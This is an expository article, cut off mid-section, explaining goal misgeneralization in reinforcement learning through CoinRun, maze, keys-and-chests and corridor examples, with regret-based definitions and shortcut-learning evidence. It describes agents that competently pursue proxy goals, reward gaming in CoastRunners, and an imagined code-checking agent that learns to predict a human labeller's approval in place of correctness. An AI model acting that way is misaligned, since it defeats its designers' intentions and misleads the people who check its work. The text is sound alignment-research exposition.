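# Building minimal demonstrations of goal misgeneralization by separating an intended goal from its proxy

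## Learning the wrong goal from correct rewards

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system, when its circumstances change, keeps the skills it learned in training but uses them to pursue a goal its designer did not intend. This can happen even if the reward was correct throughout training, because the system may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the intended goal. Researchers study the failure mostly in small video-game worlds, where they can deliberately make the two goals coincide during training and then separate them.

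### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated maze. At each step it receives an observation, such as the pixels on the screen, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. An episode is one complete run, from the starting position to the end of the game. A level is one generated instance of the environment, such as a single maze layout with its objects, and a program can generate thousands of levels.

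The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching page on the key concepts of reinforcement learning, distinguishes a plain sum from a discounted one, in which later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. Suppose a game pays a single reward of 10 at the finish and γ is 0.99. An agent that finishes after 50 steps has a return of about 6, while a detour that doubles this to 100 steps lowers the return to less than 4, even though the agent collects the same reward.

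Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiments on this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained game-playing agents with Proximal Policy Optimization, an actor-critic method, which has two learned parts. The actor is the policy and chooses the actions. The critic estimates the value of the current state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its current policy. After the actor has played for a while, the algorithm compares what followed each action with the critic's estimate. It makes an action more probable in similar situations if the return was higher than estimated, and less probable if it was lower. It also uses this experience to correct the critic's estimates, then repeats the process. Because the critic influences the actor only through training, the actor can end up pursuing something other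 than what the critic values highly.

Textbooks commonly describe the agent's goal as maximizing reward. Murphy (2024), for instance, writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards. This is a fine statement of the problem the designer sets, but it can mislead as a description of the trained network. Training uses the reward to update the network's parameters. Once training stops, the network turns observations into actions, and those observations usually don't include the reward. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a post on possible experiments, Hubinger (2019) made the same point in reply to a reader. He explained that by "RL agent" he meant an agent produced by reinforcement learning, and that whether such an agent tries to maximize its reward is a separate question.

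### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows how an agent trained with correct rewards can still pursue the wrong goal. The character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and it became good at reaching the coin. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach and tested it without further training. The agent still got past the obstacles and enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

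The intended goal here is to reach the coin, which is what the designer wants and what the agent is correctly rewarded for. The agent's behaviour better fits a proxy goal, something like "move right". A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not in every other situation. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent outside its training conditions keeps its skills but uses them for a goal other than the intended one.

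Here, an agent's "goal" is defined by its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues refer to the objective that the agent *appears* to optimize. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) states that the model need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue one. Its behaviour in a given setting only has to amount to doing some task well. Both papers also give formal definitions, but the everyday sense is enough to distinguish this failure from similar ones.

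### Two neighbouring failures

An agent in unfamiliar conditions can also have a capability failure, in which it stops acting competently towards any goal. Langosco and colleagues give a CoinRun example in the slides for their conference talk. They change the contrast of the image that the agent receives, and its skill at the game does not carry over to the altered images.

Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent, which has to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. The correct order changes from episode to episode. In training, an expert bot that visits the spheres in the right order is often present, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they leave its view alone but replace the expert with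 a bot that always visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows this bot just as skilfully and incurs repeated penalties, which is goal misgeneralization. It does this even though, unusually, it can observe its past rewards and so has evidence of its mistakes.

The scores illustrate why researchers treat the second kind of failure as more serious. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually end with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas the agent that followed the wrong bot ended far below zero. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its competence to bring about arbitrarily bad states. The more competent the agent is, they argue, the more of these states it can reach.

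The other related problem is reward misspecification, also known as specification gaming, in which the reward itself encourages the wrong behaviour. The usual illustration is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei wrote about in 2016. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to score very well by circling and hitting the same few targets repeatedly without finishing the race. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how well the agent scores on the reward it was trained with. An agent with a misspecified reward scores highly while behaving in an unintended way, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores poorly.

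Shah and colleagues borrow a scheme from earlier work that separates what the designers intend, the specification they wrote (here, the reward), and the objective that best describes what the system does. A gap between the intention and the specification is reward misspecification, or a failure of "outer alignment", while a gap between the specification and the behaviour is goal misgeneralization, or a failure of "inner alignment".

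In practice, the line between goal misgeneralization and a misspecified reward is thinner than the scheme suggests. Suppose a careless programmer attaches the reward in CoinRun to the spot in front of the right-hand wall, instead of to the coin that always lies there in training. The careless and correct versions give the same 10 points at the same moment in every training level, so training from the same random start would produce the same network. If the coin is then moved, the network counts as a case of goal misgeneralization under the correct reward, but under the careless one it is doing exactly what it was rewarded for. The two diagnoses differ only over what the reward would have been in levels that never came up. Correcting the careless reward and training again on the same levels would change nothing, because the correction only helps if some training levels put the coin somewhere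 else.

### Why training reward cannot choose between the goals

The careless programmer's case illustrates a general argument. Each update to the network depends on what the agent observed in the training levels, what it did and what reward followed. If two goals give the same reward for every course of action on every training level, swapping one for the other in the reward function changes none of these, so the updates are the same. The reward can train the agent to serve either goal well, but it cannot make the agent more likely to learn one than the other.

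Longer training does not teach the agent whether the coin or the right-hand end of the level matters, and neither do more levels with the coin at that end. CoinRun's generator can produce endless new arrangements of platforms and enemies, and these teach the agent to jump and dodge in places it has never been. But a million levels with the coin in the same position provide no more evidence about the goal than one does.

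Shah and colleagues describe the problem in terms of the network's parameters. Two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, can both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random values the parameters start from, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. For CoinRun and a similar maze, Langosco and colleagues conclude that the failure is unavoidable if the inductive biases do not match what the designer intended. This does not establish that the biases will fail to match. An agent trained on the same CoinRun levels might learn to go for the coin, either by luck or because of a helpful bias.

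Langosco and colleagues compare this with a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that the answer can be ambiguous for two reasons. The first is harmless, because some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, leave the ranking of all policies the same and so could never be detected from behaviour. The second is that the observed behaviour may be optimal under two reward functions that would call for different behaviour in a situation the observer has not yet seen. Goal misgeneralization can arise from this second kind of ambiguity when the situation that separates the two goals first occurs after training has ended.

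The argument is clearest when the two goals agree exactly, but the failure can also occur when they don't. Shah and colleagues found a milder version in a game whose training rewards contained enough information to tell the two goals apart. Pursuing the unintended goal still earned enough reward that training did not fully remove it.

### From an argument in words to an experiment

People worried about this problem before anyone had demonstrated it. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion back to at least 2016, under names such as "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers". People were persuaded largely by an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "rewards" leaving descendants, but people care less about how many they leave than about food and love, which were correlated with leaving descendants. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) then made the discussion more careful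 in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They used the term mesa-optimization for the case in which a trained model is itself an optimizer, meaning that it runs its own optimization process. They asked when this would happen and how the model's objective would then differ from the one used to train it.

This work was all theoretical, but in 2019 proposals for test environments began to appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion. In one experiment on Hubinger's list, under the heading "objective unidentifiability", the experimenter trains an agent in an environment where several simple goals would explain the reward equally well, then tests it where those goals call for different behavior. The experimenter looks in particular for a proxy that the agent pursues competently while doing badly on the true reward. Hubinger wanted this done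 because it would show which proxies models tend to learn, and because a clear demonstration could help make the case that the problem was real. Langosco and colleagues credit him with the idea behind one of their mazes, and Matthew Barnett, who also posted in 2019, with the environment of keys and chests.

They published their first results in 2021, after the AI Safety Camp, a programme for collaborative research projects, had brought most of the group together. They called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure", meaning that the agent's capabilities are robust to the change of conditions but its objective is not. Rohin Shah proposed the term "goal misgeneralization", and they adopted it in the 2022 version of the paper, partly to prevent confusion with reward misspecification and partly to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon.

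A toy game suited the state of the argument. Machine-learning researchers knew that trained systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, but they mostly had in mind systems that stop working. Earlier research had seldom distinguished these from systems that keep working towards the wrong goal. An agent that visibly runs past a coin makes the distinction hard to miss, much as the circling boat had made the problem of badly chosen rewards hard to miss. The experimenter also knows for certain what was rewarded in the game, which is seldom possible with a large system trained on human judgements. However, such a demonstration gives little evidence of how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues concede this about their own work, since they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce the failure.

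In 2019, Hubinger thought the experiment might need an optimization procedure built into the network as one of its layers, but ordinary feedforward networks, in which information passes straight through from input to output, were enough. This made the failure easier to produce than he had expected, but it left the original worry about mesa-optimization untested, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate it. An agent could run to the right because it searches through possible plans and picks the one that gets it furthest, or because it has learned reflexes for jumping and moving on, and its path through the level might look the same either way. Shah and colleagues class mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization, in which the model has an explicit search and an explicit objective. Langosco and colleagues prefer to keep the two ideas separate, because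 a model could run its own search for ways to achieve exactly the intended objective and still do harm by the means it found.

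## Choosing a goal and a proxy that coincide in training

An experimenter who wants to build a demonstration like CoinRun first needs two goals that call for the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in some other setting. Many such pairs still make poor experiments. The agent may stop acting competently as soon as the test begins, it may learn the intended goal after all, or the test levels may not separate the two goals.

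### Two prerequisites

Langosco and colleagues suggest two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. Training must be diverse enough to teach the agent skills that still work when conditions change. A proxy must also correlate with the intended goal in training, but correlate much more weakly, or even negatively, at test.

Without diverse training, agents tend to memorize simple sequences of actions. An agent that has seen only one maze can learn to go up four cells and right three, and it will walk into a wall once the maze changes. That would be a capability failure, whatever goal the designer intended. In goal misgeneralization, by definition, the agent earned a high reward in training while pursuing a different goal. This is possible only if pursuing that goal also produced high reward, so a demonstration needs a proxy that coincides with the intended goal in training.

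Together, the prerequisites mean the experimenter should vary almost everything about the levels except the relation between the two goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this in a game where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. For training, their program puts the cheese in the top-left corner of a 13-by-13 grid, turns each remaining cell into a wall with probability 25%, and starts the mouse in a free cell. The mouse has to find its way through mazes it has never seen, but the cheese is always in that corner. For the test, a second program can put the cheese in any free cell.

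A mouse with this training might still learn to go to the cheese. Langosco and colleagues stress that their two prerequisites are necessary but do not guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy instead of the intended goal. They also consider these requirements weak, since almost every real problem needs diverse training and complex environments contain many proxies. They therefore think that whether the failure occurs depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training method.

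### Four kinds of pair

Langosco and colleagues (2022) sort their experiments by what the agent pursues in place of the goal. In CoinRun, the agent pursues a direction, moving right instead of to the coin. In a maze where the cheese always lies in the upper right corner, it pursues a location. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about the experiments, groups both as "action space proxies", meaning simple rules about how to move. A commenter, adamShimi, replied that finding the corner of a maze seems much more complex than always moving right. An agent in a maze often has to turn away from the corner to get around a wall, and the 2022 paper treats the two cases separately.

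It isn't always obvious which of these labels fits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, describes the CoinRun agent as going to the coin's original location, which would make this a location proxy too. Langosco and colleagues also consider that the agent may be heading for a tall wall that faces left. On the training levels, all of these proxies produce the same behavior. An experimenter who picks "the coin" and "move right" has therefore picked the coin and a small family of proxies. Moving the coin well away from the wall can separate it from the whole family at once. This is enough to show that the agent doesn't pursue the coin, but finding out what it pursues instead takes further tests.

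The goal and proxy can also be two features of an object's appearance, as in a maze where colour and shape both identify the rewarded object in training but identify different objects at test. The object's position cannot serve as a cue because it is random in training as well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a variant with two objects, in which the cheese is always on a dish in training but apart from it at test. Collecting either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first cannot get the cheese.

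The last kind of proxy is an instrumental subgoal, something the agent needs to reach the goal. In keys and chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. As long as keys are scarce, an agent that gathers every key it sees does well. Once there are more keys than chests, the spare keys are useless. Unlike the right-hand wall in CoinRun, a key helps the agent earn the reward, so the experimenter doesn't have to arrange a coincidence and can separate the proxy from the goal just by changing how many keys the agent needs.

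### When a level separates the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define precisely what it means for two goals to coincide on a level. Write V_R(π, ℓ) for the expected return of policy π in level ℓ under the intended reward function R. Let R′ be a reward function that would pay for the proxy. The agent never trains on R′, which only serves to describe what perfect pursuit of the proxy would look like. A level ℓ is *non-distinguishing* if

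argmax_π V_R′(π, ℓ) ⊆ argmax_π V_R(π, ℓ),

where argmax stands for the set of policies that achieve the highest value. In words, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly without losing any reward.

To measure the loss on other levels, they use *regret*, the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the policy under test:

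G_R(π, ℓ) = max_ρ V_R(ρ, ℓ) − V_R(π, ℓ),

where ρ ranges over all policies. A level is then *C-distinguishing*, for a constant C of zero or more, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has a regret greater than C. In symbols,

argmax_π V_R′(π, ℓ) ⊈ {π : V_R(π, ℓ) ≥ max_ρ V_R(ρ, ℓ) − C}.

If C is 0, every level belongs to one class or the other. If C is larger, some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy in them loses some of the intended goal's reward but never more than C.

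The experiment is a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, which consists of α, β, C and two probability distributions over levels. The training distribution puts probability α on C-distinguishing levels and the rest on non-distinguishing ones. The deployment distribution, from which the test levels are drawn, puts a larger probability β on C-distinguishing levels, so 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. The shift is dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent then hardly ever meets a level that separates the goals until training is over. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove theorems about which training objectives permit goal misgeneralization under such a shift.

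These definitions fit keys and chests only loosely. An agent whose only goal is to open chests will still sometimes make a short detour for a second key if this lets it open later chests sooner. The layout and the discount factor determine how long a detour is worthwhile. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore call their levels with 3 keys and 10 chests only approximately non-distinguishing, and those with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly distinguishing.

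### A coin in a corridor

As a small example of these definitions, an agent starts at cell 5 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10. At each step it can move one cell left or right, or stay where it is. Touching a coin gives a reward of 1 and makes the coin vanish, but the episode continues. The proxy goal is to reach cell 10, and R′ would give a reward of 1 for the agent's first arrival there. The discount factor is 0.9 and a reward on the first step is not discounted, so an agent that reaches the coin after d steps has a return of 0.9^(d−1). Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same formula for their mazes, with d as the length of the shortest path to the cheese.

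When the coin is at cell 10, as in training, the agent needs five steps to reach it, and the best possible return is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The same five steps are also best for the proxy, so the level is non-distinguishing.

If the coin is in cell 7 instead, the best return is 0.9, because the coin is two steps away. An agent heading for cell 10 runs over the coin on its second step and earns the same 0.9. It has zero regret, although it would have run in the same direction without a coin. The level is therefore still non-distinguishing, even though the coin has moved.

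With the coin at cell 2, the goals conflict. The best return is 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that goes right and stays at cell 10 earns nothing, so its regret is 0.81. An agent that touches cell 10 and then comes back for the coin would satisfy the proxy equally well. It would reach the coin after 5 + 8 = 13 steps and earn 0.9¹² = 0.28, so its regret would be 0.53.

How well the test separates the goals therefore depends on the coin's position. If the experimenter puts the coin in a random cell other than the starting one, only half of the levels separate the goals, and β is 0.5. An agent that always runs right and stays there would earn an average return of 0.41, half of the best policy's 0.82. Someone who saw only this average might conclude that the agent was trying to reach the coin and doing it badly. If the coin is always to the left of the start, β is 1 and the same agent earns nothing.

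The level with the coin at cell 7 also shows why the definition of a non-distinguishing level runs in one direction only. An agent pursuing the coin can stop at cell 7, which is perfect behaviour for the intended goal but fails the proxy, so the goals do differ on this level. But training there never penalizes an agent for running on to the end, and the definition is meant to capture this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition, goal-environment ambiguity, which requires both goals to have the same set of optimal policies throughout training. Of the two levels, only the one with the coin at cell 10 meets this condition. An experimenter who wants the reward to be strictly neutral between the goals should therefore keep the coin at cell 10 in training, because anywhere else the reward arrives at a different time than it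 would if the proxy were rewarded.

If touching the coin ends the episode, a coin at cell 7 blocks the way to cell 10. No policy can then achieve the proxy, so all policies are equally good for it, including standing still, which earns no reward. The level now counts as distinguishing, even though an agent that runs right still collects the coin with no regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for such cases in their full term, "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". Calculating the regret of the expected behaviour is safer than relying on the label. Friedl and colleagues are again stricter, and call two goals substantially divergent only if, in some conditions, *every* policy that is best for the proxy does very badly on the intended goal. In the corridor with the coin at cell 2, even the highest-earning of these policies gets only about a third of the available reward.

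### Which correlations convince

Even when a goal and proxy satisfy all the definitions, a sceptic can easily object, most damagingly by disputing what the intended goal was. This is hard to dispute in CoinRun, since the game is about getting a coin and the agent is rewarded for getting it. The maze with colours and shapes is less clear. Langosco and colleagues write that going to the yellow gem instead of the red line is a case of goal misgeneralization *if* the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. The published accounts also disagree about the objects. The 2021 post has a gem in training, the 2022 paper has a line, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a diamond that was rewarded for its shape. If a reader needs to be told that the shape mattered and the colour didn't, the agent's choice of colour looks more like a reasonable guess than a failure.

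It also helps if the correlation already exists in the environment. CoinRun puts its coin at the right-hand end by default, so jbkjr and Langosco could train on the ordinary game and change only the test. In the maze, the cheese normally lies at a random spot, so they had to fix it in the corner for training. The cheese-on-a-dish environment took even more engineering. The mouse's observation is a stack of grids, with one grid each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish six identical grids to make the agent more likely to follow it. This suits their purpose, because they are testing a remedy and need the failure to occur. But their result provides little evidence of how readily an agent would follow a dish that was no more conspicuous than the cheese.

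Natural correlations also look more like those that developers might overlook. Friedl and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works, and the two will differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. This correlation comes from having a person check the answers, so no one has to add it deliberately.

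The intended goal should stay visible and reachable during testing. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin only to accessible places, but the maze programs of Abdel Sadek and colleagues sometimes put the cheese behind walls with no way through. On those levels, every policy has a return of 0 and therefore a regret of 0, so they provide no evidence about the agent's goal. A test that contains many of them is weaker than it looks. Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended goal in the test conditions, meaning that a little further tuning would make it do the task well there. Otherwise, they would call it a capability failure.

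Visibility matters because even an agent with exactly the right goal can score poorly if it lacks information. Suppose the corridor's coin is at cell 2 or cell 10 with equal probability and the agent can't see it. The agent does best to try cell 2 first, since it is closer. If the coin is at cell 10, the agent arrives after 11 steps and earns 0.35, where a sighted agent would have earned 0.66. The unsighted agent's average regret is 0.15, even though its only goal is the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this irreducible regret.

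For similar reasons, the experimenter should change as little as possible between training and test beyond separating the goal from the proxy. Commenting on the 2021 post, Jacob Hilton pointed out that one of its analyses used two slightly different versions of CoinRun, so the coin's position was not the only thing that changed. He still had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

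Finally, training should contain enough information to learn the intended goal. This requirement conflicts with the others, because a perfect correlation like CoinRun's gives the cleanest test but no evidence about which goal matters. A more demanding experiment lets the goals differ a little in training. In Shah and colleagues' game with apples, shields and monsters, the agent receives a reward for eating apples and never for picking up shields, but an agent that overvalues shields still does well in training. If the agent still learns the wrong goal, a lack of information in training can't explain the failure. The result is less clear-cut, however, since the agent may end up somewhere between the two goals.

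### The objection that nothing settles the intended goal

As the careless programmer's case showed, the same agent can count as a failure under one intention and a success under another. A critic can therefore object that the coin is the goal, and the agent's behaviour a failure, only because the experimenter decided so afterwards.

The intended goal depends on what the designer wants and, in CoinRun, also on how the game's program works, not on the training levels. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), call the goal correctly specified because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. This rule also holds in the test, so when the coin moves, the reward moves with it and the experimenter doesn't have to relabel anything.

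Shah and colleagues give an example without a neural network. Alice wants an AI assistant to book her flights, and the assistant learns her preferences from two of her past choices. It scores each flight using weights for cost, number of stops and flying at night. Alice wants cheap daytime flights and, above all, no stops, so her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. Both times, however, she took a night flight because it was the only one without a stop. Her dislike of stops explains both choices, so the assistant can also learn weights of 1, −5 and 2, which fit the data perfectly but imply that she likes expensive night flights. It then books the worst flight on the list the next time she needs one. This is still a failure, because Alice does prefer cheap flights even though her past choices didn't reveal it.

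Friedl and colleagues prove that if training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, and if the training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may produce one that misgeneralizes. The critic's premise that nothing in training distinguishes the two goals therefore explains how the failure is possible, and is hardly evidence that the failure isn't real.

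The objection is right that the CoinRun agent didn't overlook any evidence or reason badly. The fault lies in the choice of training levels. The objection is also stronger outside games, where designers may never have considered the rare situations in which two goals diverge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward for the intended goal is reliable in these situations, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may go wrong there. If designers don't know what they would want in such a situation, they may have no settled intention for the agent to miss.

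### The objection that the result is built in

Another objection is that the outcome is certain before the experiment begins, because researchers create a correlation, break it, and then report that the agent followed it.

The prerequisites for goal misgeneralization are not sufficient to produce it, so the agent could still have gone to the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that it failed to do so in repeated training runs with different random seeds, so the failure wasn't a fluke of one run. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six grids for the dish to make it more prominent than the cheese, which they would have had no reason to do if a correlation in training were enough to produce the failure.

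The complaint is also weaker against CoinRun than against the mazes. Langosco and colleagues took their games from Procgen, a collection designed to encourage robust generalization, and the coin's usual place was part of the original game. They did choose where to move the coin, but that doesn't weaken a demonstration that the failure can happen, since one genuine case is enough.

These examples can't be used to estimate how often goal misgeneralization occurs. Researchers looking for goal-proxy pairs that produce the failure will tend to publish the ones that do, so readers will hear less about agents that learned the intended goal. Shah and colleagues propose a more systematic approach: vary at test the features that stayed fixed during training, and estimate what fraction of them lead to goal misgeneralization. That fraction would also account for the agents that generalize correctly.

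## Predicting which of the two goals the agent will learn

When two goals coincide in training, the reward does not determine which one the agent learns, so other factors must. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features, or on features that the network's inductive biases favour. It may also be denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often than the intended goal.

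### Simplicity, salience and density

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post that grew out of a summer-school discussion, explains why simplicity might matter. In a network with only three parameters, a goal that fixes one parameter can be achieved by any setting on a surface, while a goal that fixes two can be achieved only by settings on a line. Training is more likely to end up on the surface than on the line, so the agent should usually learn the goal that needs fewer parameters.

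The post applies this to CoinRun by comparing "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The second goal contains the first, so it must be more complex. But the designer only wanted the agent to get the coin, and it isn't obvious that this takes more parameters than getting to the end. The post presents the idea as a guess and proposes experiments without running any. One reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. On this view, the rule that the first updates strengthen most has an advantage.

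Simplicity for a person also differs from simplicity for a network. "Get the coin" is a short instruction, but the network has to pick the coin out of a grid of pixels. A feature's salience is how readily the network picks it out.

Density could matter because rewards in these games are rare. Langosco and colleagues give it as one possible reason their keys-and-chests agent learned to collect keys, though they did not vary density separately. They also cite 2010 work by Satinder Singh and others, who noted that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward if it trains on a proxy. Controlled evidence on simplicity and salience is much better, but most of it comes from image classifiers.

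### Useful features and easy features

A shortcut feature, such as the lake behind a duck, goes with the right answer in the training data but doesn't define it. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested which features networks use when several are equally useful. In their training images of simple objects, colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. In the test images, these features varied independently. With three classes, a network that relies entirely on colour scores 100% if the researchers mark its answers by colour and 33.3% if they mark them by any other feature.

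Scimeca and colleagues found that colour scored near 100% in all three types of network they tested, far above the other features. A convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking barely changed over ten random starts. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on size instead. They also found that far more parameter settings rely on a favoured feature than on the others, and that networks tend to favour features with shorter descriptions. Both findings support the argument about surfaces and lines, at least for classifiers.

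Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, went further and varied two things separately. A feature's *predictivity* is how often it indicates the right label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Each of their artificial examples starts from two numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s. The sign of z_c matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of z_s matches it no more often than that. The input is a list of 100 numbers,

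x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s,

where w_c and w_s are fixed random directions. Raising α_s makes the shortcut stronger in the input without making it any more informative.

One study trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on 900 combinations of the two features. It compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier, averaging over ten runs. When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they even favoured a shortcut that was right less often than the core feature. In one setting, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased towards it.

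Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for a simplified, very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Such a network relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where a is the amplification and μ increases with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. By this rule, the less reliable feature wins once its amplification is about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation uses several approximations, so that figure only illustrates the trade-off. In a purely linear network, amplification makes no difference.

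In images, an object's size has a similar effect to amplification. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. The network relied too much on the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive. With photographs of birds, the network relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at classifying birds shown against the wrong background.

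An experimenter can therefore favour a proxy by making it larger or repeating it in the input, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with the dish. The size effect might also help explain the CoinRun result, since the wall at the end is much taller than the coin, although Langosco and colleagues did not vary the coin's size. But the evidence for these effects comes from classifiers, which receive the right answer for every image. A game-playing agent receives only occasional rewards, and its own actions determine what it sees.

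### The yellow line, the yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues used one of their mazes to test whether an agent would follow colour or shape. In training, the goal was a yellow diagonal line at a random place. In the test, they replaced it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both at random places. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), leaving out the cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. It navigated well, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, and seemed to have learned to look for the colour.

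*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that objects in this maze often disappear from the image the agent receives. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. Objects that remained visible were one to four coloured pixels in size. An agent that headed for the gem may often not have seen the line.

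The researchers built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects redrawn so that their shapes stayed visible. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and the training levels. Most of the agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, so poor visibility cannot fully explain the preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many of the agents chose it.

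Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how the agent receives colour. Its image has separate red, green and blue channels, each a grid of numbers. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. If it relies on green, a red line is hard to see and the yellow gem stands out. It can see both a green line and a yellow gem, and presumably chooses the line for its familiar shape. An agent that relies on red would do the opposite. Which channel an agent relies on is arbitrary and can change with the seed.

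In a version with plain black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But one agent liked the green line best and the yellow gem least, so it had apparently learned something about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line, which appears in only one channel, and expected them to generalize correctly. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose the gem, and the researchers say they cannot explain why.

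### Training on one goal and then another

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies many more combinations of colour and shape. Its agents move around 8-by-8 mazes in which each cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives a reward of -0.1. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal object or after 200 steps. The object is black, red or blue and is shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, giving 12 possible goals.

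Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps, each on a different black or red goal. They left out blue at this stage because red and blue each fill one channel, so blue would mirror red. This gave them 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

For the test, the researchers added the color green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and they recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

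Nothing in training determines how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, as in chess rankings. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of being chosen. Scores like these can only fit an agent whose choices are consistent, meaning that if it usually chooses A over B and B over C, it also usually chooses A over C.

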